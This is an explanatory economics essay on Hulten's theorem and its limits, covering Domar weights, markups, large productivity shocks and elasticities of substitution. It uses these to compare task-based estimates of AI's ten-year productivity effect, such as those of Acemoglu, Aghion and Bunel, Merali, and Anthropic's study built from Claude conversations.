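# Hulten's theorem and its limits in estimating AI's effect on productivity

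## What Hulten's theorem says and when it holds

Hulten's theorem links productivity in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. Economists have long used it to work out which industries a country's growth came from. Lately they have also applied it to artificial intelligence, usually to estimate how much richer a country becomes when AI reduces the time some tasks take, for example by halving the time needed to translate a page. For a small enough improvement, the theorem implies that the answer depends only on the size of the improvement and how much the economy spends on those tasks.

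The quantity to explain is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. TFP growth is the growth in output that more labor and capital do not account for. Domar (1961), in *On the measurement of technological change*, preferred to call it the "Residual". American studies of the time attributed 80–90% of the growth in output per unit of labor to it, and Domar pointed out that it included the effects of better management, healthier workers and economies of scale as well as technology.

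To get from single producers to the whole, one needs weights. A producer's share of GDP counts only its value added, which is its sales minus the materials and services it buys from other firms. Its Domar weight is its total sales divided by GDP. The theorem then reads

$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{sales of producer } i}{\text{GDP}},$$

where $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$ and $d\log$ stands for a small proportional change. Domar had proposed the weights as a rule for adding up. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that the rule measures something real: the weighted sum equals the rate at which the most an economy can produce from given labor and capital expands.

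In a hypothetical economy with two firms, a fabric maker sells its whole output, worth 60, to a clothing maker, which sells clothes worth 100 to households. Nobody buys anything else, so GDP is 100 and the Domar weights are 0.6 and 1.0. If both firms become 1% more productive, GDP rises by 1.6%.

The weights add up to more than 1 without double counting. Hulten explains that greater efficiency in one sector produces more intermediate goods, which raise output in the sectors that use them. Here, the fabric maker produces 1% more fabric with the same workers. Fabric makes up 60% of the clothing maker's costs, so the extra fabric alone yields about 0.6% more clothes. The clothing maker's own improvement applies to all its inputs, including fabric, and adds a full 1%. Weighting the two firms' gains by value added (0.6 and 0.4) would give only 1.0%, because those gains are measured against total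 output. Value-added weights work if the gains are also measured against value added, since one more unit of clothing from the same inputs is a 2.5% gain on the clothing maker's value added of 40.

Applying the theorem to AI means treating tasks as the producers. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, model an improvement in one of a firm's inputs by relabeling that input as a separate producer that sells to the firm. Contract review inside a law firm, for example, becomes a producer whose sales equal what the firm spends on contract review. The Domar weight of a task is therefore its cost as a share of GDP. If tasks that cost 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, bases an estimate on this version of the theorem.

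### Why sales are enough

It helps to imagine a planner who knows every production method in the country and assigns workers, machines and materials so as to make final output $Y$ as large as possible. Producer $i$ makes

$$y_i = A_i \, F_i(\text{labor, capital, materials}).$$

The planner cannot use more of any good than producers make, and the total supply of labor and capital is fixed. Each good then has a shadow price $p_i$, the amount by which final output would rise if the planner had one more unit of that good without having to produce it.

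Real economies have no such planner, but the first welfare theorem shows that a competitive economy without distortions reaches an allocation that no planner could improve on. Market prices in that economy equal the shadow prices, so an economist can use the price of fabric to measure the value of an extra unit.

Now let producer $i$ become slightly more productive, and suppose at first that no worker or machine moves. The producer makes $y_i \, d\log A_i$ extra units, each worth $p_i$. Final output rises by $p_i y_i \, d\log A_i$, and dividing by GDP gives

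$$\frac{d\log Y}{d\log A_i} = \frac{p_i y_i}{\text{GDP}} = \lambda_i.$$

People and materials do move when prices change, but in an efficient economy the last hour of a given kind of labor is worth the same everywhere. If that hour is worth 30 dollars, moving it from a bakery to a mill loses 30 dollars of bread and gains 30 dollars of flour. The two values differ noticeably only when many hours move, so the benefit of reallocation grows roughly with the square of the productivity change. For a 1% improvement, that benefit is on the order of 0.01%. This is an example of the envelope theorem, which says that when someone has already chosen the best option, adjusting to a small change in circumstances adds nothing to a first approximation.

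Once one has the sales figures, several other features of the economy therefore do not matter to a first approximation. Baqaee and Farhi list the shape of the supply network, the elasticities of substitution (how readily buyers and producers switch between goods when relative prices change), returns to scale, and how easily labor and other inputs can move between uses. In their example, Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so a 1% loss of productivity in either should reduce US output by about 0.04%. This equality holds only for small shocks. Most people would expect a large failure of the power supply to do far more harm than a large failure of Walmart, and Baqaee and Farhi show that they are right.

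### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires changes to be small because the formula keeps the weights at their starting values. Halving the time a task takes may be too large a change for that. The theorem also requires that the goods and tasks already exist. A product that nobody sells today has a Domar weight of zero, so a new drug, or a kind of work that nobody did before AI, adds nothing to the sum, however valuable it turns out to be.

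The derivation also holds the capital stock fixed, which matters when estimating GDP rather than TFP. *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) extends the theorem over time. In its model, a productivity gain confined to one year raises that year's GDP by the Domar weight, and raises later GDP only through the extra capital built out of the gain. This later effect can be large. Hulten had earlier calculated that productivity growth accounted for 34% of US output growth between 1948 and 1966 on the conventional measure, and for nearly 64% after counting the capital accumulation it induced.

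The remaining condition is that the economy is efficient. Hulten assumed competitive equilibrium, in which prices equal marginal costs and each input earns the value of what its last unit produces. When the economy is inefficient, the theorem can be wrong even for the smallest change in productivity.

### Markups and misallocation

Suppose the clothing maker faces little competition and charges a markup, a price above its cost. It still sells clothes worth 100 and buys fabric worth 60, but it now pays 20 in wages and keeps 20 as profit. The fabric maker's sales are 60% of GDP, as before, but fabric is now 75% of the clothing maker's costs (60 out of 80). An input's share of costs determines how much it contributes to production, so a 1% productivity gain in fabric making raises output by 0.75%, not the 0.6% that the theorem predicts.

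Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, work out the general case. They define a cost-based Domar weight, $\tilde\lambda_k$, which is 0.75 for the fabric maker, and show that with fixed supplies of labor and other factors

$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_k \tilde\lambda_k \, d\log A_k \;-\; \sum_k \tilde\lambda_k \, d\log \mu_k \;-\; \sum_f \tilde\Lambda_f \, d\log \Lambda_f.$$

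Here $\mu_k$ is producer $k$'s price divided by its marginal cost, $\Lambda_f$ is the share of national income that goes to factor $f$ (labor, for example), and $\tilde\Lambda_f$ is that factor's cost-based weight. The first sum is the gain from better technology with each producer's share of resources held fixed. The other two sums together measure the gain or loss from resources moving between producers. If factor shares fall by more than changes in markups explain, resources have moved toward producers with high markups. This raises output because those producers restrict sales to keep their prices high, and so were too small to begin with. If every price initially equals marginal cost, the reallocation terms cancel and the formula reduces to Hulten's.

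The reallocation effect can matter as much as the technological improvement. Suppose two firms each have half of an economy's sales and use only labor. One sells at cost and the other charges 50% more than cost. By Hulten's formula, a 1% productivity gain at either firm raises output by 0.5%. If buyers switch readily between the two products, with an elasticity of substitution of 3, the formula that Baqaee and Farhi derive for this kind of economy gives 0.7% when the high-markup firm improves. It gives 0.3% when the other firm improves, because the gain draws workers away from the high-markup firm, which was already too small. At an elasticity above 6, an improvement at the firm selling at cost lowers total output. Elasticities, which can be ignored for tiny changes in an efficient economy, therefore matter here.

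Economists have to estimate how far real economies are from efficient. For the United States, Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the movement of market share toward high-markup firms accounted for about half of TFP growth between 1997 and 2015, and that removing markups altogether would raise TFP by about 15%. In 1954, Arnold Harberger put the cost of monopoly at 0.1%. Baqaee and Farhi's figures are tentative because their database of firms may not represent the whole economy, they had to impute which firms buy from which, and they treat markups as the only distortion. But even a fraction of 15% would matter next to a forecast of AI's effect that is itself a few percent or less.

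### Jobs that pay more than the going wage

Wages can be misleading in the same way as prices. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the same workers could earn elsewhere. Unions, licensing rules, bargaining, or an employer's wish to motivate staff can create these rents. Firms have the strongest reason to automate these jobs because each hour of labor saved there is worth the most to them.

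"You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes (2026) in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*. For example, a firm may pay a worker 27 dollars an hour when the worker could earn, and produce, only 20 dollars an hour in the next-best job. If a machine can do the same hour's work for 24 dollars, the firm saves 3 dollars by buying it. But the economy uses 24 dollars of resources to free an hour of labor worth 20, so it is 4 dollars poorer. A study of the firm would find an 11% cost saving, and applying Hulten's theorem would count that saving as a national gain.

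For a single group of workers, and leaving aside the knock-on effects on other groups, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula comes down to

$$d\log \text{TFP} = s\,\delta\,\big[(1+\rho)\,\pi - \rho\big],$$

where $s$ is the group's share of national income, $\delta$ the fraction of its employment that machines take over, $\pi$ the average cost saving, and $\rho$ the pay premium in the automated jobs. The term with $\pi$ is Hulten's: the cost share of the tasks times the saving. The final $\rho$ is the loss from pushing people into jobs where they produce less. With a saving of 30% and a premium of 35%, the bracket is 0.405 minus 0.35, and about 86% of the gain disappears.

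Their full model of the US economy from 1980 to 2016, with 500 demographic groups competing for work, produces nearly the same result. Cost savings from automation raised TFP by 3% over the 36 years, but the loss of well-paid jobs offset 2.7 points of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3%. With a premium of 20%, the loss offsets 60% of the savings and the net gain is about 1.3%. With a premium of 50%, automation lowers TFP by 0.47%.

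The premium is the better supported of the two inputs. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured it using pay gaps between industries and occupations, the wages people lose after a layoff, and quit rates (workers seldom leave jobs that overpay them). Their estimates ranged from 19% to about 45%. The other input, the 30% saving, comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and they applied it to every industry because they lacked other data. In the simplified formula, a saving of 50% would cut the offset from 86% to about 52%. They also assume that pay premiums do not shrink in response to automation, though if premiums shrank only partially, some of the loss would remain.

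None of this is an estimate for AI, since the data stop in 2016. The loss also arises only when a machine takes over a task and the worker has to move to other work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a tool that makes people faster at work they keep doing causes no such direct loss, even if the work is overpaid. Multiplying a task's share of GDP by its cost saving gives the same figure in both cases.

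## What changes when productivity gains are large

Hulten's theorem weights each task by its initial share of spending. If AI makes a task several times faster, that share usually changes, so the initial weight no longer measures the value of further improvements.

A large gain is a long series of small ones. If translation becomes five times as fast, it first becomes 1% faster, then another 1%, and so on for about 160 steps. Hulten's theorem holds at each step, but with the Domar weight that translation has by then. If the weight shrinks along the way, the later steps add less than the first ones did. In their 2019 paper, Baqaee and Farhi prove that the second-order term, the correction that Hulten's estimate needs, is this change in the weight:

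$$\frac{d^2\log Y}{d(\log A_i)^2} = \frac{d\lambda_i}{d\log A_i}.$$

When producer $i$'s productivity rises from 1 to $A_i$, output therefore changes by approximately

$$\log\frac{Y}{Y_0} \approx \lambda_i \log A_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda_i}{d\log A_i}\,(\log A_i)^2.$$

The $\lambda_i \log A_i$ term is Hulten's theorem, a first-order approximation. The correction to it is negligible for a 1% improvement but can be large for a fivefold improvement.

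### Which way the weight moves

Take a set of tasks that makes up a share $s$ of all costs in an economy where labor is the only input. Let $\theta$ be the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and all the others.

If workers can move freely, they earn the same wage everywhere, so a 1% productivity gain makes the tasks about 1% cheaper relative to the rest. Buyers respond by using $\theta$% more of them relative to the rest. Relative spending on the tasks changes by the difference, $\theta - 1$ percent, and the second-order term is

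$$s(1-s)(\theta-1).$$

If workers cannot move, the same gain yields exactly 1% more of the tasks, and the price must fall by $1/\theta$ percent before buyers will take the extra amount. The second-order term is then

$$s(1-s)\left(1-\frac{1}{\theta}\right).$$

When $\theta$ is below 1, tasks are complements and both expressions are negative. A law firm that drafts contracts faster still has to negotiate them, so it soon has all the drafts it can use and spends a smaller share of its budget on drafting. The overall gain is then smaller than Hulten's figure. With substitutes ($\theta$ above 1), buyers switch to the improved tasks so much that spending on them rises, and the overall gain exceeds Hulten's figure. When $\theta$ equals 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the lower price and higher quantity cancel out, so spending shares stay constant and the theorem is exact for a gain of any size.

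Labor mobility matters because, when tasks are complements, the ones that have not improved hold back output. At $\theta = 0.5$ the correction is twice as large when labor is fixed, because workers cannot move from the faster tasks to the slower ones. Baqaee and Farhi consider fixed labor more realistic in the short run and mobile labor better suited to the medium and long run, so the mobile version is a better fit for a ten-year forecast.

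The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest when the tasks AI improves make up half of costs, and it shrinks to zero as their share approaches 0 or 1. If AI improved every task equally, relative prices would stay the same, so spending would not shift and output would rise by the full amount of the gain.

The same terms apply to losses, but there complements make the damage worse than Hulten's theorem predicts. This explains why losing much of the electricity supply would do more damage than an equal loss at Walmart. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), Baqaee points out that electricity's share of spending would rise sharply after such a loss, while Walmart's would fall because shoppers can go elsewhere.

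Baqaee and Farhi conclude from other economists' estimates that sectors tend to be complements, while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes. Their main simulation of the US economy uses an elasticity of 0.9 between the goods that households buy from different industries, 0.5 between labor and purchased inputs, and almost zero among purchased inputs. It therefore matters whether a gain is measured at one firm or across an industry. A translation agency that adopts a better tool can win customers from its rivals, but when every agency adopts the tool, the extra customers have to come from outside the industry, and there are fewer of them. Neither finding establishes how easily people can substitute between tasks within one job, which is where most studies of AI measure time savings.

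### A fivefold speedup

For mobile labor and a constant elasticity, Baqaee and Farhi also derive an exact formula. With one improved set of tasks, it becomes

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[(1-s) + s\,A^{\theta-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\theta-1}},$$

where $A$ is the factor by which the tasks speed up. At $\theta = 1$ the formula becomes $Y/Y_0 = A^s$. Suppose the tasks account for 20% of costs. Output then rises as follows:

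| Elasticity $\theta$ | Tasks 10% faster | Tasks 5 times as fast | Tasks infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.89% | 26% | 56% |
| 1 | 1.92% | 38% | no limit |
| 2 | 2.00% | 80% | no limit |

For the small gain, the elasticity hardly matters. For the large one, it changes the answer by a factor of four.

To illustrate the first row, suppose a team needs 100 hours for a project, 20 of them for tasks that AI can speed up, and each project requires all its tasks in fixed proportion. After a fivefold speedup, the 20 hours become 4 and the project takes 84. The team can now complete 100/84, or about 1.19, projects in the time one used to take. Even if the 20 hours fell to zero, the other 80 would remain, so output could not rise by more than 25%.

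At every elasticity below 1, output can rise by at most a factor of $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\theta)}$, which is a gain of 56% at an elasticity of 0.5. This ceiling rises with the elasticity because a large supply of the improved tasks can better make up for a shortage of the others. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Their model of AI and growth assumes that tasks are complements, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite.

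The ceiling rises if the other tasks also improve. Suppose a second set of tasks, also 20% of costs, becomes five times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, the two speedups together raise output by 65%, whereas compounding two separate gains of 26% would give 60%. Each improvement makes the other more valuable because it removes part of the bottleneck. When the tasks are substitutes, the combined gain is smaller than compounding would give, because the two sets compete for the same spending.

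If labor cannot move, the fivefold speedup yields a gain of 19% at an elasticity of 0.5, the same as perfect complements yield with mobile labor. At an elasticity of 2, the gain is 56%, compared with 80% when labor is mobile.

For gains this large, even the second-order approximation can be poor. At an elasticity of 0 it gives 12%, while the exact answer is 19%. The exact formula is also limited because it uses one elasticity for the whole range of prices. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, warns against this for large time savings. For example, a slightly lower gold price might not lead anyone to replace steel with gold, but a 99% price cut could lead people to make many things out of it. An elasticity estimated from small price changes may therefore not hold for a fivefold speedup. Cunningham prefers to trace how much time people spend on a task at each speed, which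 requires far more data.

### The measure of the gain implies an elasticity

A fivefold speedup cuts the time a task takes by 80%, raises the logarithm of its productivity by 1.61, and increases output per hour by 400%. Multiplying these three measures of the same speedup by the tasks' 20% share gives 16%, 32% and 80%, which look like competing estimates of the aggregate gain.

The formula for mobile labor shows where each calculation belongs:

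$$\theta=0:\quad 1-\frac{Y_0}{Y} = s\left(1-\frac{1}{A}\right)$$

$$\theta=1:\quad \log\frac{Y}{Y_0} = s\log A$$

$$\theta=2:\quad \frac{Y}{Y_0}-1 = s(A-1)$$

Multiplying the 20% share by the 80% time saving gives 16%, which is exact for perfect complements. This is the fall in the time needed to produce the old output, and it corresponds to a 19% rise in output from the old amount of time. Multiplying the share by the log gain gives 0.32, which is exact for a Cobb-Douglas economy and means a 38% rise in output. Multiplying the share by the 400% boost gives 80%, which is exact when the elasticity of substitution is 2. For tasks that become only 10% faster, the three products are 1.82%, 1.91% and 2%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

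An economist who uses whichever measure a study reports has therefore chosen an elasticity, perhaps without meaning to. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) similarly points out that applying the logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem to a large change means assuming that people do 1% more of a task whenever the time it takes falls by 1%.

The natural measure of a productivity gain at a given elasticity of substitution also depends on whether workers can move. If they can't, it is the time saving at an elasticity of 0.5, and the 400% boost only for perfect substitutes. At an elasticity of 1, it is the log gain whether or not workers can move.

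### What shifting weights did to past growth

Between 1948 and 2014, spending in the United States moved toward industries whose productivity grew slowly. Economists call the resulting drag on aggregate growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. To measure it, Baqaee and Farhi kept each industry's actual productivity growth but froze the Domar weights at their 1948 values. With the weights frozen, US TFP would have grown by about 87% by 2014, compared with the actual 68%. Applying Hulten's theorem with 1948 weights would therefore have overestimated TFP growth by more than a quarter, even with exact knowledge of every industry's future productivity.

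The gap reflects more than complementarity, since households may also spend a larger share on slow-growing industries because they have become richer or their tastes have changed. Baqaee and Farhi's calculation includes shifts from all of these causes. The cause matters when measuring living standards. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2023) find that the Baumol effect is twice as important for their preferred measure of welfare if the shift comes from changes in income or tastes rather than from substitution.

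Oil is an example of a loss. Crude oil's share of world GDP rose from 1.8% in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, as producers restricted supply and the price soared. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Weighting that fall by oil's 1972 share of GDP, as Hulten's theorem does, implies that world output fell by 0.23%. Weighting it by the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, which is 4.7%, implies a fall of 0.61%. The size of the production shock is debatable, but the ratio between the two results does not depend on it.

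### Why averaged weights cannot forecast

Averaging works because the exact effect of a gain depends on the weight at every level of productivity between the old and the new. If the weight changes fairly steadily, the average of its first and last values is close to its average over that whole range. In the fivefold example with an elasticity of 0.5, the tasks' share of costs falls from 20% to 10%. Applying the 15% average to the log gain of 1.61 gives a 27% rise in output, close to the exact 26%. Baqaee and Farhi found that for US growth since 1948, averaging the first and last weights came much closer to the actual figure than using the 1948 weights alone.

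A forecaster does not know the final weight, and predicting it requires the elasticity, which measures how people respond to the lower cost. Even once the final weight is known, using the average of the initial and final weights means attributing the whole change to productivity, although changes in tastes or incomes may have caused part of it.

The new weight alone is not enough to estimate the gain, which also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Cunningham considers a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of people's time. If the tasks took up 10% before the speedup, output rises by 8.7% at an elasticity of 0 and by 40% at an elasticity of 2. If they take up 10% afterward, output rises by 40% at an elasticity of 0 and by 8.7% at an elasticity of 2. In this second case, tasks with an elasticity of 0 (perfect complements) must have taken up about 36% of people's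 time before the speedup, so the speedup freed a great deal of time. Tasks with an elasticity of 2 must have taken up only about 2%. Estimates based on surveys of how current AI users spend their time therefore require a different calculation from estimates based on job descriptions written before AI.

With both lists of tasks, one can at least bound the productivity gain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an engineer who divides the day equally between writing documents and writing code. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the engineer does the old mix of work 67% faster. The new mix, which contains much more code, would have taken 200% longer without AI. The true gain lies between these bounds, and is 124% if the engineer's output is Cobb-Douglas. If coding is only twice as fast, the bounds are 33% and 50%. The bounds are reliable only if people know how much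 AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly. The upper bound can also be far too high when people take up work they would never have done at the old speed.

Changes in how people spend their time can also reveal the elasticity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applies the mobile-labor formula to the AI company Anthropic, which reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If coding and other research were perfect complements, research output could at most double and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, so the eightfold increase rules out perfect complements. With an elasticity of 0.5, an eightfold increase would require coding to be 23 times as fast per hour and to take up only 17% of researchers' time. Kwa doubts that the change was so extreme,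 and infers an elasticity of at least 0.5.

The weak point is the code count, because AI may write more lines for the same function and researchers may produce code of little use now that it is easy or fun to write. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4, which is still too much for perfect complements but compatible with a lower elasticity than before. An elasticity for coding at one AI company also would not show how easily an economy can substitute between, say, legal work and nursing.

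## Estimates that apply the theorem directly to AI

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on national productivity set these complications aside. They choose a share of tasks and a gain per task, then multiply the two. Haskel and Corrado, who study productivity measurement, call this "task accounting". They note that projections of AI's boost to annual labor productivity growth over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points, and that most of them use this method. The 0.12 figure comes from Acemoglu, whose formula several others have reused with different inputs.

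### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain over ten years is a product of four numbers:

$$\underbrace{0.200}_{\text{exposed}} \times \underbrace{0.23}_{\text{profitable}} \times \underbrace{0.27}_{\text{labor cost saving}} \times \underbrace{0.535}_{\text{labor share}} \approx 0.0066.$$

The first is the share of work exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had asked GPT-4, an AI model, to rate how much of each of 19,265 tasks AI, or software built on it, could affect. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. Acemoglu counted only tasks where the answer was more than half. He weighted occupations by their total wages and got 20%, which he assumed was also the share of GDP. This share is uncertain. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a similar cutoff and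 gets 40% of labor income, which would double Acemoglu's productivity estimate if his other inputs stayed the same.

The 23% is the share of exposed tasks for which firms can profitably use AI. It comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), and Acemoglu applied it to all AI because he had no comparable figure for other kinds. Multiplying it by the exposed tasks' share of GDP gives 4.6% of GDP.

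Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging the results of two experiments. ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at short writing tasks, and an AI assistant made customer-service workers about 14% faster. The average is a 27% saving on labor. Labor makes up 53.5% of costs where exposed tasks are found, so the overall saving is 14.4%. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 55.8% faster, because the programming task was unusually well suited to the tool. Including it would raise the final result to 0.89%.

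Acemoglu estimates a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, which he regards as an upper bound. Many people still quote 0.71%, the figure in his April 2024 draft. The two figures differ because the draft used a labor share of 0.57.

Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered work that AI can learn easily. He calls a task easy to learn if people can observe whether the result was good and a simple rule links actions to results, as in boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because much depends on context. There is also no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from, so an AI model trained on doctors' decisions would tend to perform like an average doctor. A classifier trained on 500 hand-labeled tasks put about 73% of the exposed work in the easy group. For the hard tasks, Acemoglu assumed a labor saving of 7%, half the customer-service figure,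 which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, but it has little effect on the total, which would be 0.48% even with no saving on hard tasks.

"I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," Acemoglu said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, though he also called the figure disappointing.

### From TFP to GDP

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes extra investment worthwhile. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 0.43, Acemoglu's TFP gains of 0.66% and 0.53% imply GDP gains of 1.16% and 0.93%.

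He also considers a larger investment boom, modeled on earlier waves of automation, which raises the GDP gain to between 1.4% and 1.56%. This assumes that all the new capital arrives within ten years and that investors do not demand a higher return for supplying it. In his model, the additional growth does not make households better off, because they give up consumption to pay for the capital.

Acemoglu started from the smaller response because generative AI did not seem to require huge investments beyond those of the companies that build the models. Those companies' spending has since become very large. Epoch AI (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In Acemoglu's framework, such investment can raise GDP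 without changing the TFP estimate.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and the draft's labor share of 0.57 but replaced the other three numbers:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068.$$

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their higher exposure figure, 60%, accounts for a factor of three. It comes from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks people perform. This is the least secure of their changes, because the 60% is a share of tasks and they had to assume that the share of GDP is similar.

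Their argument about profitability is stronger. The 23% reflects what AI cost at the time of the study, so using it for a decade assumes that AI does not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues project that the profitable share after ten years will be about 30% if costs fall by 10% a year, 50% if they fall by 22% a year, and 80% if they fall by half each year. Acemoglu considered the 30% case, which gives a TFP gain of about 0.9%, but called even a 10% annual decline "quite aggressive".

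Aghion and Bunel included the programmers when estimating the saving per task, and used the gain of about 25% that the customer-service workers reached after a few months. Their lowest and highest inputs give 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, so the estimate depends heavily on the inputs chosen.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured the gain per task with newer models and then projected it forward. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either without AI or with one of thirteen models. Those with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute. Pay per task was fixed, so this mainly measures speed. Models released a year later cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali assumes this continues and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade:

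$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5} - 1 \approx 1.751, \qquad 0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.199.$$

The result is a gain of about 20% over ten years. It is much larger than Acemoglu's partly because it leaves out the profitability factor. Merali assumes that running AI costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage, so every exposed task is worth handing over. Applying Acemoglu's 23% would reduce the result to 4.6%.

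A second reason is how Merali measures the gain. The 175% is a rise in output per hour, while Acemoglu's 27% is a reduction in cost. The 81.3% premium in the experiment is equivalent to a time saving of about 45%, which is less than twice Acemoglu's figure, though Merali puts it at three times. Each measure suits a different elasticity. Merali's formula gives about 11% with the log gain (1.01) and about 7% with the time saving (64%).

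The choice of year also affects the estimate. A ten-year total should use year ten, because productivity at the end of the decade depends on the tools people have then. On Merali's trend, that would raise the 20% estimate to 36%. The estimate based on time savings would rise only from 7% to 9%, because there is less time left to save on tasks that are already quick.

The gain also may not be the same across all exposed work. AI raised base earnings by 83 cents a minute on analysis and writing. The rise was 18 cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But the participants had only a basic chat interface, so the experiment provides little evidence about newer AI agents that can operate such tools themselves.

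### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Anthropic economists Tamkin and McCrory (2025) analyzed 100,000 user conversations with the company's AI model, Claude. They had Claude estimate how long the work in each would have taken a competent professional without AI, and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

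To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched each conversation to an O\*NET task. Claude also estimated the share of each occupation's working week spent on each task, and they weighted the occupations by total wages. They measured the gain on a task as the logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample.

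If the whole US economy adopts the models of late 2025 over ten years, labor productivity grows by an extra 1.8% a year. Multiplying that by labor's 0.6 share of income gives an extra 1.08% a year for TFP. Software developers contribute 19% of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute little.

An AI model, Claude, supplied the time estimates, which raises concerns about their accuracy. Tamkin and McCrory checked them in two ways. First, they reworded the question, which made little difference: estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Second, they compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation with recorded times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although Claude saw only a title and a short description. On a logarithmic scale, the developers did clearly better, with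 a correlation of 0.67 compared with Claude's 0.46.

These checks leave the most important number, the time saving, largely untested. They test only estimates of how long work takes without AI, and the recorded times cover only software. A correlation also cannot detect a consistent bias. If Claude's estimates of unassisted time were all double the true times, the correlations would be unchanged, but the true saving would be 60% instead of 80%, and the 1.8% would fall to about 1.0%. Tamkin and McCrory found that Claude tends to overestimate.

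Other limitations also bias the estimate upward. The conversations do not show how long people later spend checking or correcting the output, and people probably bring Claude the versions of a task where they expect it to help most. Randomized experiments have typically found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in some cases AI slowed people down. The estimate could also be too low, because it holds AI's abilities fixed for a decade and leaves out gains from reorganized firms and faster research. Anthropic presents the 1.8% as an exercise based on current use, not a forecast, and lowered it in January 2026 after allowing for failed tasks.

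### Where the sixteenfold gap comes from

The four calculations have the same structure, so their inputs can be compared directly. Tamkin and McCrory do not report a single share of tasks, so the table gives the share their result implies if AI speeds up every task it helps with by 80%.

| Estimate | Share of tasks counted | Gain per task | Labor share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
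| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 0.27 (cost saving) | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 0.40 (cost saving) | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Tamkin and McCrory | about 11% | 1.61 (log gain) | 0.60 | 10.8% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 1.75 (rise in output per hour) | 0.57 | 19.9% |

Anthropic's figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's. A rough split of the gap is

$$\frac{1.61}{0.27} \times \frac{0.112}{0.046} \times \frac{0.60}{0.535} \approx 6.0 \times 2.4 \times 1.1 \approx 16.$$

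The split is only approximate because savings differ from task to task, but the gain per task is clearly the largest part. That factor of six has two sources. An 80% saving is about three times a 27% saving, and taking the logarithm doubles it, from 0.80 to 1.61. Acemoglu did not take logarithms; doing so would have raised his 0.27 only to 0.31.

The factor of 2.4 comes from different assumptions about adoption. Acemoglu starts with a larger share of work that AI can do, 20% compared with the 11% implied by Anthropic's estimate, but he then removes 77% of the exposed tasks as unprofitable. Tamkin and McCrory assume that everyone adopts AI for every task where AI use was observed.

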